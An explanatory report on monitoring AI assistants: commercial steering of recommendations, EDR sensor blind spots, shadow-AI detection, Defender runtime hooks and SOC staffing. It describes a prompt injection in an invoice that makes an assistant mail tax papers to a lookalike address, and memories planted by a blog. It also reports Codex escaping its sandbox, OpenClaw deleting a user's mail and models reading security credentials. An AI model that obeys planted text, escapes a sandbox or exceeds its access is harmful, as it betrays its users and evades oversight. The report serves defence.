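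An assistant can also steer the user through the questions it asks before recommending anything. In a simulation with 40 test cases, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) compared neutral questions about a shopper's needs with questions slanted towards a sponsored product's strengths. The slanted questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. The shoppers were simulated, so the result is weak evidence about real shoppers. Steering through questions also leaves no advertisement to label. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about answers that favour a whole category of products without naming one.

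### Why security tools don't notice

Suppose Anna's assistant recommends an overpriced hotel because of the memory that the travel blog planted, and she books it. Her browser had opened a normal link to a website she uses every day. The memory may be on the assistant company's server, where nothing on her laptop can inspect it. No program read a file without permission, and Anna approved the payment herself. Antivirus software, a sandbox and the macOS permission windows all worked correctly but didn't prevent the harm, because they control access and the harm came from bad advice.

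Ad blockers don't help much either. EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses, matched only 4.5% of the ad links that Pouryousef and colleagues found. Many of the others start at the tool's own address or an ordinary shop's, and blocking those would also block the results Anna wanted.

Microsoft could detect the poisoned links because they contained words such as "remember" and "trusted source". Security staff can search their company's email for such links, but a marketer can easily choose other words. Nobody can recognise a biased recommendation from one answer, since the hotel might really suit Anna. The experiments revealed bias only because the researchers assigned the sponsored label at random and compared many choices. Anna can make a rough comparison by asking the same question again with memory turned off.

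### What would limit commercial influence

Processing data on the device would keep the company that runs the assistant from building a profile of Anna, as long as the assistant doesn't send its notes back. The encrypted virtual machine that Meta has promised for Muse could give similar protection in the cloud. But an assistant on Anna's laptop is as vulnerable to planted memories and biased product lists as one in a data centre.

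Memory that users can inspect helps against both kinds of influence, but only if they look. Muse's users can read its files, though most may not know it. When a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may stay in the chat, and Time Canada reports that Muse has instructions not to mention this. Planted memories also look ordinary. "Prefers this blog for travel advice" is something Anna might have said herself. She could recognise it as planted if the assistant stored the date and the link next to each memory.

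Keeping advertising data separate would limit the use of Muse's profiles, but outsiders can't currently check whether Meta does this. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that keeping payment out of the recommendation itself matters even more, because putting sponsored books first had little effect until the model started arguing for them. OpenAI's design, which places ads below the answer, is sound in this respect if the answer is independent of the ads. Salvi and colleagues propose independent audits of the hidden instructions that companies give their models, which could test whether it is.

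Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each ad that comes through a tool carry a standard label stating who the advertiser is, why the ad was selected and where its link leads. The assistant's app could then display the label even if the model leaves it out. This would work only if sellers applied the label honestly, and they have a reason not to, since models in the shopping experiments chose labelled products less often.

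Users have one simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a request of about thirty tokens that removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models, except when those products were harmful, which is when users most need protection. A user also has to suspect a bias before making the request.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires an ad to disclose that it is an ad, who is behind it and why the user sees it, and the FTC requires clear and conspicuous disclosure. These disclosures work only if the user sees them, but an assistant may read the label and pass on only the recommendation. Lawmakers could require that the user be shown the label, or ban assistants from arguing for products whose sellers pay the assistant's operator. They could also give rights to people like Anna's brother, who appear in an assistant's profiles but have no account where they can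 change settings.

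## What security software can see of an assistant's actions

The sensor, the part of an EDR product that runs on the device, can record much of what an assistant does when it runs commands, changes files or sends data. It has nothing to record when the assistant only gives bad advice, such as recommending the wrong hotel. Its records show fairly well what a program did, but they don't show who wanted it done.

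### What a sensor records

The operating system notifies a sensor when certain events happen, and the sensor stores a record of each. For a program start, the record usually contains the time, the account, the full command with its options, and the parent, which is the program that started the new one. The parent and the options can show that a program was started in an unusual way. In the Nx attack of August 2025, an installation script started Claude Code with an option that skips approval prompts. Few people start an assistant that way, so an analyst would have had good reason to look further based on the record alone.

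Sensors cover files less completely. They generally record when a program creates, changes or deletes a file but leave out most reads, because even an idle computer reads files constantly. A sensor may therefore have no record that a program opened Anna's tax return.

For a network connection, the sensor records the program, the time, the remote address and often the domain name the program looked up, but encryption hides the content. The sensor also records logins to the computer and attempts to read the places where the system stores passwords. If an assistant uses a saved token to log in to a mail account, the login happens inside an encrypted connection, and only the mail service records it.

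On Windows, Microsoft's free tool Sysmon logs program starts and network connections, and an administrator can also have it log domain lookups and the program that made each one (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). Commercial sensors for Windows have usually added a kernel driver so that they can block events as well as record them. On a Mac, commercial sensors use Apple's Endpoint Security interface, which works without third-party code in the kernel. They also need Full Disk Access, the permission that Apple is tightening because of assistants. Linux sensors use the kernel's audit system or eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after checking them for unsafe operations.

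### Two orders, one log

Suppose Anna has 23 tax papers in a folder and an assistant that runs in her terminal and can use her mail account. In one case, she asks it to sort the papers and send them to her accountant. In the other, she asks it only to sort them, but an invoice contains a hidden sentence telling the assistant to send everything to an address that resembles the accountant's. A typical sensor might record this:

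| Anna asked the assistant to send the papers | The invoice told the assistant to send them |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 Terminal starts the assistant, account "anna" | 15:40:03 Terminal starts the assistant, account "anna" |
| 10:02:19 Assistant connects to the model's provider | 15:40:12 Assistant connects to the model's provider |
| 10:02:48 Assistant starts a shell, which moves 23 files | 15:40:39 Assistant starts a shell, which moves 23 files |
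| 10:03:05 Shell creates "tax-2026.zip" | 15:40:58 Shell creates "tax-2026.zip" |
| 10:03:14 Assistant connects to Anna's mail service | 15:41:07 Assistant connects to Anna's mail service |

The two logs differ only in their times. The recipient's address is inside the encrypted connection to the mail service, so it appears in neither log. If the hidden sentence had been an instruction to upload to the attacker's own server, the last line would have contained an unfamiliar address, which an analyst could have investigated.

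To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs Anna's request, the text that the model read, and its tool calls.

| Missing record | Anna's order | The invoice's order | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Sort the papers and send them to my accountant | Sort the papers | The assistant's transcript, on the device or with its provider |
| The text the model read | 23 ordinary papers | The same papers, one with a hidden sentence | The transcript; the invoice itself, if it still exists |
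| The tool calls | Send mail to the accountant | Send mail to a similar address | The transcript; the mail service also has the recipient |

Assistants that run on the device usually keep their transcripts in the user's own folders. OpenClaw stores them beside its settings, and Claude Code has a history folder for each project. The provider of a cloud model may also keep a copy. Meta stores Muse's record on its own computers.

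A transcript stored in Anna's folders is easy to collect, but any program running under her account, including a hijacked assistant, can alter it. A company that wants to rely on transcripts should copy each entry to another machine while the assistant works. Even a complete transcript doesn't prove which sentence caused an action. But if Anna only asked the assistant to sort her papers and it then mailed them to a stranger, an investigator has enough evidence to act.

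### Assistants that nobody approved

A company can only collect transcripts from assistants it knows about, and employees install many without asking. Security staff call these tools "shadow AI". Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules.

The two researchers sort the tools into nine classes and look for six kinds of evidence on a Windows computer: the program's identity, its behaviour while it runs, its network connections, installation records, configuration files, and traces of past use.

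| Class | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line assistants | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All except installation records |
| Desktop assistants | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT | All except behaviour |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | All except behaviour |
| Add-ons for code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Connections, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
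| AI browsers and browser add-ons | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, past use |
| Toolkits for building assistants | CrewAI, LangChain | Connections, installation |
| Home-made assistants | A short script that calls a model | Behaviour, connections |
| Supporting software | MCP servers, which supply tools | Behaviour, configuration |

Home-made assistants are the hardest to find. One can be a script of a few dozen lines that needs no installer, and Windows records only that Python, a general-purpose program, ran.

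EDR often catches unknown malware by its behaviour, such as a word processor starting a command shell. Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone can't identify an assistant. They describe a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections, and ι(p) is the set of names that identify the program and the services it contacts. Suppose an assistant a and an ordinary script b behave identically, so β(a) = β(b). Any detector f that uses only behaviour must give f(a) = f(b), so it either misses the assistant or wrongly flags the script. The researchers call such a pair "behavioural twins".

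The proof is trivial and applies only when two programs' activity looks identical to the security software. A model's answers arrive in a distinctive stream of small pieces, which a more refined detector might use to tell an assistant from other programs. But close resemblances are common on a programmer's computer, where ordinary installation tools also download data and run commands.

### Agent Detector and its test

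Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that uses both behaviour and identity to detect AI assistants. It scans a Windows computer every hour and compares what it finds with a list of 39 tools and 184 addresses or address ranges of AI services. It flags a program as a probable assistant if the program is connected to a model and has started a command shell, directly or through another program. It doesn't read prompts or documents, and it doesn't block anything. If it finds an unapproved tool, it opens a window about the company's AI policy, which the user has to acknowledge.

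Windows lists the numerical address of each connection, but the address alone may not identify the AI service, because many AI services share addresses with unrelated websites. Agent Detector therefore checks Windows' short-lived record of recent domain lookups (the DNS cache) to see which name led to that address. This step is unnecessary for Claude because Anthropic publishes addresses reserved for its models.

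For the test, the researchers wrote 12 imitation assistants. Most kept a connection to a real AI service open, using an invalid key so that no model answered, and sent harmless commands to a shell. The test also included three AI components that weren't assistants, and nine harmless programs. Three of those nine matched imitation assistants exactly, except that they contacted a different service, such as a library of Python packages. The researchers ran everything five times on one laptop and compared Agent Detector with three simpler rules.

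| Detection rule | Assistants found in most runs, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| A script with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as the argument predicts. The broader one also flagged the Windows file manager on the first author's computer. The name rule scored zero because none of the imitations used a known product's name. Real products are much easier to find, and Agent Detector gave the expected result for all nine the researchers checked on the same computer. A scan took about 0.15 seconds.

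The perfect score is a best case. The researchers had corrected the detector after seeing it fail on five of these programs, so those five were no longer a fair test. They also scanned within seconds of starting each assistant, while the lookup was still in the DNS cache. In another test, they kept assistants connected to four services with shared addresses and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. Agent Detector identified the service in only 168 of 288 scans, and never after the first five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss such an assistant.

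One imitation assistant worked in bursts, as real assistants often do, and Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. It missed three others: one that ran for five seconds between scans, one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, and one inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine that many programmers run on Windows. An EDR sensor that records continuously would capture the five-second run, but someone would still need a rule to recognise it.

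In an early run, Agent Detector attributed one of the test programs to the AI coding assistant that was running the experiments. This was correct, since the assistant had started the program, but the researchers had to launch the test programs differently to get usable results.

Their paper also contains a model of how unapproved tools could multiply, because assistants write scripts and some of those scripts call models themselves. Let X be the number of such tools in month t and A the number of employees who use an unapproved assistant:

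X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t)

Every month, each of these employees adds ρ tools and the company removes a share δ of the existing ones. A share φ of the tools can create more without human involvement, at a rate σ. If σφ is larger than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially. The model gives companies a reason to start counting their tools, but it is not a forecast, because Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ.

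Agent Detector can establish that Anna has an assistant. By design, it can't show what she asked it to do with her tax papers.

### What Microsoft Defender added in 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft added two features for assistants to Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product. One finds known assistants on a company's computers, and the other inspects what some of them read and do.

The first became generally available on October 29 for Windows and macOS and covers more than 50 assistants and MCP servers, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026). Security staff get an inventory that lists each assistant's name, version, user, device and configured MCP servers. Defender counts one entry per user, device and type of assistant, so in Microsoft's example, Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears once.

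The inventory also shows risky settings. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, suggests searching for assistants that approve their own actions under an account with access to important systems. Another view maps what an assistant could reach through its user's accounts. In Shteinberg's example, a ChatGPT desktop app has no cloud permissions of its own but inherits access to a company's encrypted data and key material. Staff can use this map before an attack to decide which accounts to restrict first.

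The second feature, runtime protection, addresses the missing evidence by using hooks, which are points where an assistant pauses and passes information to another program. Microsoft says Defender receives the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response, and scans them for prompt injection. In Anna's case, Defender would receive the hidden sentence when the assistant read the invoice, before the assistant sent any mail. An administrator can choose whether Defender blocks the action or only records the detection.

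A sensor without hooks can detect an assistant's actions only through their effects. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* notes that Defender can still observe what happens on the device later, but with less context.

Runtime protection was still in preview at the end of October, and only on Windows. In June it supported only Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line assistant, with OpenClaw and Codex promised next. It also required test versions of Defender's updates, and Microsoft's antivirus had to be the active one. Microsoft has since added network inspection for some assistants that lack hooks, and coverage varies between products. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026), an outside analyst's report, notes that companies using another firm's EDR get neither feature and that Defender customers need the Plan 2 licence.

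Defender also has to judge whether a piece of text is an attack. The setup guide recommends recording without blocking for a week or two to look for false alarms, but it gives no rate for false alarms or missed attacks. Screening models helped only modestly in the INFUSE tests. Those models were different products from Defender, but the result is a reason not to treat a lack of Defender alerts as proof that an assistant is safe.

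In November, Microsoft connected the inventory to its tools for managing company computers. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that administrators can now find 60 types of assistant on Windows and restrict those they haven't approved. Defender recognises products, though, so the inventory can still miss a script that an employee wrote.

### What administrators get from the assistants themselves

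Coding assistants currently give administrators the most information. Through their hooks, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line assistant can pass on the request, the text and the tool calls, which were missing from Anna's logs. Claude Code and Codex can also send activity records to a server of the company's choice. In early 2026, both left the text of prompts out of these records by default. An administrator who kept that setting would see that Anna's assistant had used a mail tool, but not what she had asked for.

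Security software may not keep every record it can read. Microsoft's documentation describes Defender storing detections, not every prompt it scans. If Defender misses the sentence in the invoice, it probably won't have kept a copy for the investigator. A company that wants a copy has to collect transcripts separately.

For desktop apps such as ChatGPT and Claude Desktop, Defender's inventory shows administrators the version, the user and the connected MCP servers. They can see from this what the app could reach, but not what it did.

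Cloud platforms can keep fuller records of the assistants they run. According to Microsoft (2026), its Agent 365 service for managing a company's assistants can show what an assistant was asked, what it did, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. This works for connected platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Salesforce, but only where the platform supports it. Logging is easier on cloud platforms because the platform runs the assistant and can write the log itself, where the assistant can't access it.

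Anna has none of these services at home. She can read her assistant's transcript, if she knows where it is, and look in her Sent folder, which would probably be enough in the case of the stolen tax papers.

### Blind, or in the best position

Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike both sell products for watching assistants on the device, and both present the endpoint as the place to do it. CrowdStrike's *Securing AI Where It Executes* calls the endpoint "the new control point" for the security of assistants. Despite its title, Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) ends by calling the endpoint the only place that allows continuous visibility, so its complaint is about older EDR products and not about the device.

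An ordinary EDR sensor can record several of the attacks described in earlier sections. When Codex escaped its sandbox by starting a second copy of itself, the command included the option that turned off the protections. When Hagenah's tool stole data from Recall, it loaded a foreign code library into a Windows program, which EDR sensors also record. The evidence of these events would have existed, but a company would have needed a rule or an analyst to pick them out.

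The claim is much fairer for the tax papers, where each recorded event is normal. Shteinberg describes the problem more carefully, saying that assistants run as ordinary processes and that security teams get little of the context they need to understand what an assistant did. Microsoft also sells a remedy, but the two logs support Shteinberg's description.

The device is a good place to monitor an assistant that works there, because a sensor can connect each action to a program and a user. The sensor is still useful when the device leaves the office network, and when the model runs locally and sends nothing over the network. But much of an assistant's work happens on other computers. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's mail, a sensor on her Mac mini could at most have recorded connections to the mail service. Muse does most of its work in Meta's cloud.

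Darley therefore argues in *Rethinking Security* that companies need records from cloud services and identity systems as well as EDR. She co-founded Geordie, which sells oversight of assistants, so this conclusion also suits her company. It is still the most convincing of the three positions, although she underestimates how much coding assistants do on the endpoint when she says that assistants rarely run only there. In the case of Anna's papers, the sensor records the program and the time, the transcript records the request, and the mail service records the recipient. No single product on the laptop has all of this information unless it also collects the assistant's own records.

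### A log full of private matters

The most useful evidence, prompts and tool responses, is also the most private. A command line rarely reveals much about Anna's life, but a prompt may mention her illness or a plan to leave her job, and tool responses contain the documents the assistant reads. If her employer logs everything the model reads, the log will include her tax papers and letters from people who never agreed to the logging. Such a log resembles the first version of Recall, except that it covers every employee and sits on one server.

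For this reason, Canale and Soulis chose to have Agent Detector record very little. It stores the name of a setting that holds a secret key but never the key itself, and it checks when a history folder last changed without opening the files. They still warn that hourly detections form a timeline of when a person works with an assistant.

Under the EU's data protection rules, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting employees' data and may collect only what its purpose requires. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that a sensor scanning every laptop hourly needs a formal assessment of its effects on employees' rights. In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before introducing such monitoring. The window that users have to acknowledge doesn't count as consent, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely.

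To reduce the exposure without giving up the evidence, a company could centrally log tool names, times and recipients, and keep an encrypted copy of the full text for a few weeks. Staff would open the text only after an alert, with a second person's approval. This would have been enough to investigate the invoice. This approach fails if nobody notices the theft until the text has been deleted, so the right retention period depends on how quickly the company usually discovers attacks.

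### The sensor as a risk

A sensor needs broad system access, so its faults can do great damage. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, its EDR product, on Windows computers around the world. The update was a small file of detection rules. One rule referred to a 21st input value, but the sensor supplied only 20, so Falcon's driver tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. An ordinary program that did this would crash alone, but the driver ran in the kernel, so Windows crashed too.

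CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million computers. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment, although no attacker was involved.

Microsoft has since built a way for sensors to work outside the kernel, the Windows endpoint security platform, which became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), security products can use it to monitor and block activity involving programs, files and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Windows has ways to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in early 2027, and in the same quarter Microsoft plans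 to release a preview version of Defender that uses it.

The change should make a repeat of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage less likely, but it won't remove all security drivers from the kernel soon. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has, which suggests its driver will stay.

Moving a sensor out of the kernel also doesn't reduce what its operators can do. They can stop programs and disconnect computers, and many EDR products let them run commands on any device they manage. Somebody who steals their credentials may get the same powers over the whole company. During OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026, its models read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's own security sensors. If a sensor also receives every prompt, such a thief would get the employees' conversations too, so a company should decide who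 can read those records before it starts collecting them.

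## Who watches the alerts: staffing security day and night

A sensor's alerts help only if someone acts on them, and many attacks happen at night. Suppose Anna's employer has 2,000 laptops, each with an assistant. The figures are illustrative, and any company can substitute its own in the calculations.

### From alert to repaired laptop

One evening Anna leaves a coding assistant running. At 2:10 am it starts a second copy of itself with the sandbox turned off, as Codex did in Forever's tests, and an EDR rule raises an alert. An analyst in the SOC first triages the alert, which means quickly deciding whether it deserves more attention. Some of Anna's colleagues turn the sandbox off on purpose, so the analyst checks whether she does too and what the second copy did next. Analysts close most alerts at this stage as false alarms.

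This one doesn't, so the analyst investigates. The analyst follows the assistant's transcript to a planted instruction file and searches other laptops for the same file. Meanwhile, the analyst isolates Anna's laptop by having the EDR software block every connection except its own. This stops an assistant whose model runs in a data centre, because it can't reach the model. An assistant with a local model could keep deleting files, so the analyst also has to end the program.

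Recovery takes longer because someone has to restore files, reverse changed settings and replace every password and token that the assistant could have read. Afterwards, the team tunes the rule to ignore colleagues who use the option legitimately. A busy team can easily put off this tuning, although it saves the most work later.

Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reported in October that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had listed ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, from preparation to reporting.

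### Five people for one seat

A week has 168 hours. An analyst with a 40-hour contract who is present 80% of the time, after holidays, illness and training, covers 32 of them. To keep one seat occupied day and night, the company therefore needs:

168 / (40 × 0.8) = 5.25 analysts

One analyst working at night can't investigate Anna's laptop and watch for new alerts at the same time. Staffing two seats day and night takes 10.5 people, so the company has to hire 11, or one for about every 180 laptops. The 11 don't include a manager or anyone to write rules.

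Some large companies place teams on different continents so that nobody has to work nights. That makes the jobs more pleasant, but filling each seat around the clock still takes 5.25 people.

### A thousand false alarms

The number of seats also depends on the number of alerts. Suppose the 2,000 assistants perform a million actions a day, or 500 per laptop, such as opening a file or running a command. Ten of the million are malicious. The security software detects 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

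With N actions, M of them malicious, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are real is:

dM / (dM + f(N − M))

Here dM is 9.9 and f(N − M) is almost exactly 1,000. The team gets about 1,010 alerts a day, and about 10 of them are real, so an analyst who opens an alert has a 1% chance of finding an attack. If there were only one malicious action a day, the team would still get 1,000 false alarms, and the chance would fall to 0.1%.

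At ten minutes each, 1,010 alerts a day take 168 hours of work. That fills 21 eight-hour shifts, or seven seats staffed around the clock, for which the company would need 37 analysts. Two seats can handle only 288 alerts a day, so if the analysts picked alerts at random, they would see about three of the ten real ones.

If the false-alarm rate falls tenfold, to 0.01%, the team gets 110 alerts a day, and one in eleven is real. Reading them takes 18 hours, so one seat is enough on average. But most assistants work when their users do, so one seat isn't enough at the busiest times. If all 110 alerts arrived within eight office hours, the company would need more than two people reading them at once.

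Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the workload, adding a tenth of an alert a day. But the software then misses one malicious action every hundred days instead of one every ten.

The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats each action separately. A hijacked assistant usually does several odd things in a row, and EDR products group related alerts into one case. But a harmless assistant that does something unusual fifty times also produces a large group of alerts that someone has to read.

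### How real teams compare

The SANS Institute, a US company that trains security staff, surveys security operations centers (SOCs) every year. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of them operate around the clock and that the most common size is 2 to 10 people. Both figures can be true only if many teams get help or define "around the clock" loosely, because a team of five can't quite keep one seat occupied day and night. The survey's typical SOC has ten people, who could fill almost two seats if they only watched alerts, but they also investigate, tune rules and repair things.

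Outsourcing is part of the explanation. Of the 443 respondents who described how their SOC handles alerts, 183 (41%) outsourced at least some of this work. Other teams have someone on call at home.

The 79% probably overstates how well protected an ordinary company is. Banks, technology firms, security companies and government bodies made up more than half of the respondents, and a company with no SOC would have had little reason to take part.

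Analysts are also hard to keep. The most common time in the job was three to five years, and only 4% stayed for ten or more. If each of the 11 analysts at Anna's company stays four years, the company has to replace almost three a year, and each new analyst needs months to learn what is normal there.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 people about security operations centers (SOCs). Lack of skilled staff was the most common choice for main obstacle, but only 14% chose it from a long list. Only 32% thought that management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 59% of 69 security executives surveyed separately.

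When asked what keeps people in a security operations center (SOC), 26% of respondents named meaningful work, 24% career progression, 16% training and 14% money. Closing a thousand false alarms a day can fairly be called meaningless work, so a badly tuned rule may drive analysts away as well as waste their time. Woollacott (2026), in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, reported that security teams spend most of their time on triage and on gathering data by hand.

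### Half an hour to spread

How long an alert can safely wait depends on how fast the attacker moves. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide for organisations, collects measurements from security firms. In 2025 criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of the intrusions another firm investigated, data theft took 72 minutes. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

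An intruder takes an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, and an analyst can read almost three alerts in that time. If the alert about Anna's laptop is fourth in the queue, an intruder moving at that speed will have reached another machine before the analyst has finished with it. If the team only works office hours, an intruder who arrives on Friday evening has about sixty hours before anyone reads the alert.

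These figures describe intruders moving through a company's network. A hijacked assistant may not need to move, because it already has access to what the attacker wants. In the tax papers example, 64 seconds passed between the assistant starting and the connection that sent the files. No analyst could have prevented that by reading alerts, but one could still have kept the attacker from using the assistant again and told Anna whose data had been taken.

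### What the agencies said

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (summarised in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which a language model carries out much of a break-in. Developers wrote these programs for authorised security tests. Combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, they let an attacker search many organisations thoroughly at little cost.

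The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploit and wrote that ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published a few days later, agrees that the speed and scale of attacks have changed but the techniques and targets have not. By then, CISA had responded to many such incidents at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations.

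The FBI followed on December 5 with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. ("Super intelligence" is the term a Trump administration order prescribes for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI didn't identify the victims or the attackers.

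For now, many of these attacks are easy to notice. The tools send bursts of requests too fast for a person to type, and one popular tool, ARTEX, may leave the word "artex" in a victim's logs. But an attacker can change that name in seconds, and the NCSC warns that later tools may be harder to notice.

The NCSC's claim about good practice is believable, but it covers only attacks the agency has seen, and the agency is more likely to see noisy attacks than quiet ones. Good practice is also hard, because it includes finding every forgotten key and unprotected connection in a company, which many companies have failed to do for years.

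A week later the NCSC sounded more alarmed. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no planted flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. An update can't fix a flaw that only the attacker's model has found, so good practice may prevent a smaller share of attacks in future, but limiting what each system can reach would still reduce the damage.

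Most of this advice concerns attackers who use AI to break in from outside, and only a small part addresses an attacker who takes over an assistant inside the company. The FBI wants any internal AI tool that reads outside text, such as emails or invoices, to be blocked from making payments, changing records or altering settings until a person confirms. That would help against instructions planted in the text, but Anna would have more approval prompts to answer.

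### Hired monitoring

A company that can't hire 11 analysts can pay a provider to watch its alerts, a service often sold as managed detection and response. Crowley's 2026 survey describes two common arrangements. The provider either covers nights and weekends or does the first triage at all hours and passes difficult cases to the company's own staff.

Firms that use a provider save money by sharing seats. A firm with 20 laptops and the same rates as Anna's employer gets about ten alerts a day, which take 1.7 hours to read. To have someone ready at any hour, it would need 5.25 analysts, who would be idle most of the time. A provider could serve 14 such firms from one seat, so each firm would pay for little more than a third of an analyst, plus the provider's other costs and profit. In practice, a provider would take fewer firms per seat because alerts come in waves.

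The provider's analysts understand attacks but know little about the customer. They can't tell whether Anna meant to send her tax papers to that address, and at 3 am they may find nobody to ask. The contract should therefore state what they may do without asking. If a token is stolen at night and the provider only sends an email, the service adds little, because the email will go unread until morning.

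A provider with access to many customers is also an attractive target. In one case described by the FBI, attackers compromised a provider and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. A small firm is probably still safer with a provider than with nobody on duty, but it should give the provider only the access the contract requires.

### AI triage

Language models can read alerts faster than people. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used AI tools in the SOC, but only 36% had made them part of a defined procedure. A year earlier, SOCs ranked AI tools last among their technologies for satisfaction.

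The results of a later survey were more favorable to AI. Swimlane, which sells security automation, questioned 500 security workers in the US and the UK in August and September 2026, according to *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026). *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AI had reduced respondents' repetitive work but that some feared for their careers. The fear is reasonable, because junior analysts learn the job by doing triage. If they stop doing it, a company may have nobody in five years who can tell when the AI is wrong.

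These surveys measure what staff think of the tools, not how many real attacks the tools dismiss, which is what a buyer most needs to know. Suppose an AI triage tool closes 90% of the false alarms at Anna's company but also closes 5% of the real alerts. The analysts' work falls from 168 hours a day to 18, as it did when the false-alarm rate fell tenfold. But the company now misses about four malicious actions a week, up from fewer than one.

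Rereading closed alerts is a slow way to check the tool's decisions. If analysts reread 50 of the 900 alerts that it closes each day, they will find a wrongly closed one about once every five weeks. It is faster to stage harmless attacks and count how many the tool dismisses. The company could demand this test before it buys the tool.

A triage model is also exposed to prompt injection, like any other assistant, because alerts contain file names, commands and other text that the attacker may have written. The FBI notes that some attack tools already label their traffic with reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". These labels may mislead a model as well as a tired analyst.

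Attackers can tolerate hundreds of failures by their AI, but a defender's AI does real harm if it wrongly closes one alert or shuts down the payroll system. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, possibly in part for this reason. David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because fully automatic defence isn't mature enough to rely on. AI triage is useful for gathering the transcript, the user's role and similar past cases before an analyst decides, but most buyers don't have the evidence needed to let it close alerts on its own.

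### Automatic isolation

The FBI recommends that companies configure their systems to isolate affected machines and cancel stolen credentials automatically, and that staff review the action afterwards. CISA wants named people to be approved in advance to carry out containment steps that the company has already tested. Both measures save staff the time of finding someone at night with the authority to decide.

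The false-alarm rate also limits the use of automatic isolation. If every alert at Anna's company isolated a laptop, the 1,000 daily false alarms would disconnect nearly 800 of the 2,000 laptops, some of them more than once. Employees would soon demand that the company turn the feature off. Even at the tenfold lower rate, almost 100 people a day would lose their connection.

Automatic isolation therefore suits only rules that are almost never wrong. A rule that misfires once in a million actions would disconnect one innocent person a day, which the company could probably tolerate. A rule that detects an assistant starting a copy of itself with its protections off might qualify, once the team has excluded people who do this on purpose. The company could also isolate laptops more readily at night, when doing so usually disturbs nobody.

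A smaller response disrupts less work when it is wrong. Some security software receives an assistant's tool calls before they run, as Defender does for some products. It can block a single call and leave the laptop connected, so a false alarm would delay Anna by a minute instead of a morning.

Isolating a laptop doesn't cancel a mail token that the assistant has already sent to an attacker. An assistant that runs in the cloud, like Muse, also keeps working on Anna's accounts after her laptop goes offline. In these cases the company also has to cancel tokens automatically, and it should find out beforehand which programs will stop working when it does.

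### Giving the team less to watch

Giving assistants fewer permissions reduces the number of actions that need an alert, while the other remedies deal with alerts that already exist. Suppose Anna's employer confines assistants so that 80% of their actions take place on copies of files, with no access to the network or to passwords. A malicious action there fails or damages only a copy, so the security team can stop raising alerts about it. If the ten malicious actions a day are spread evenly across all actions, two can still do harm.

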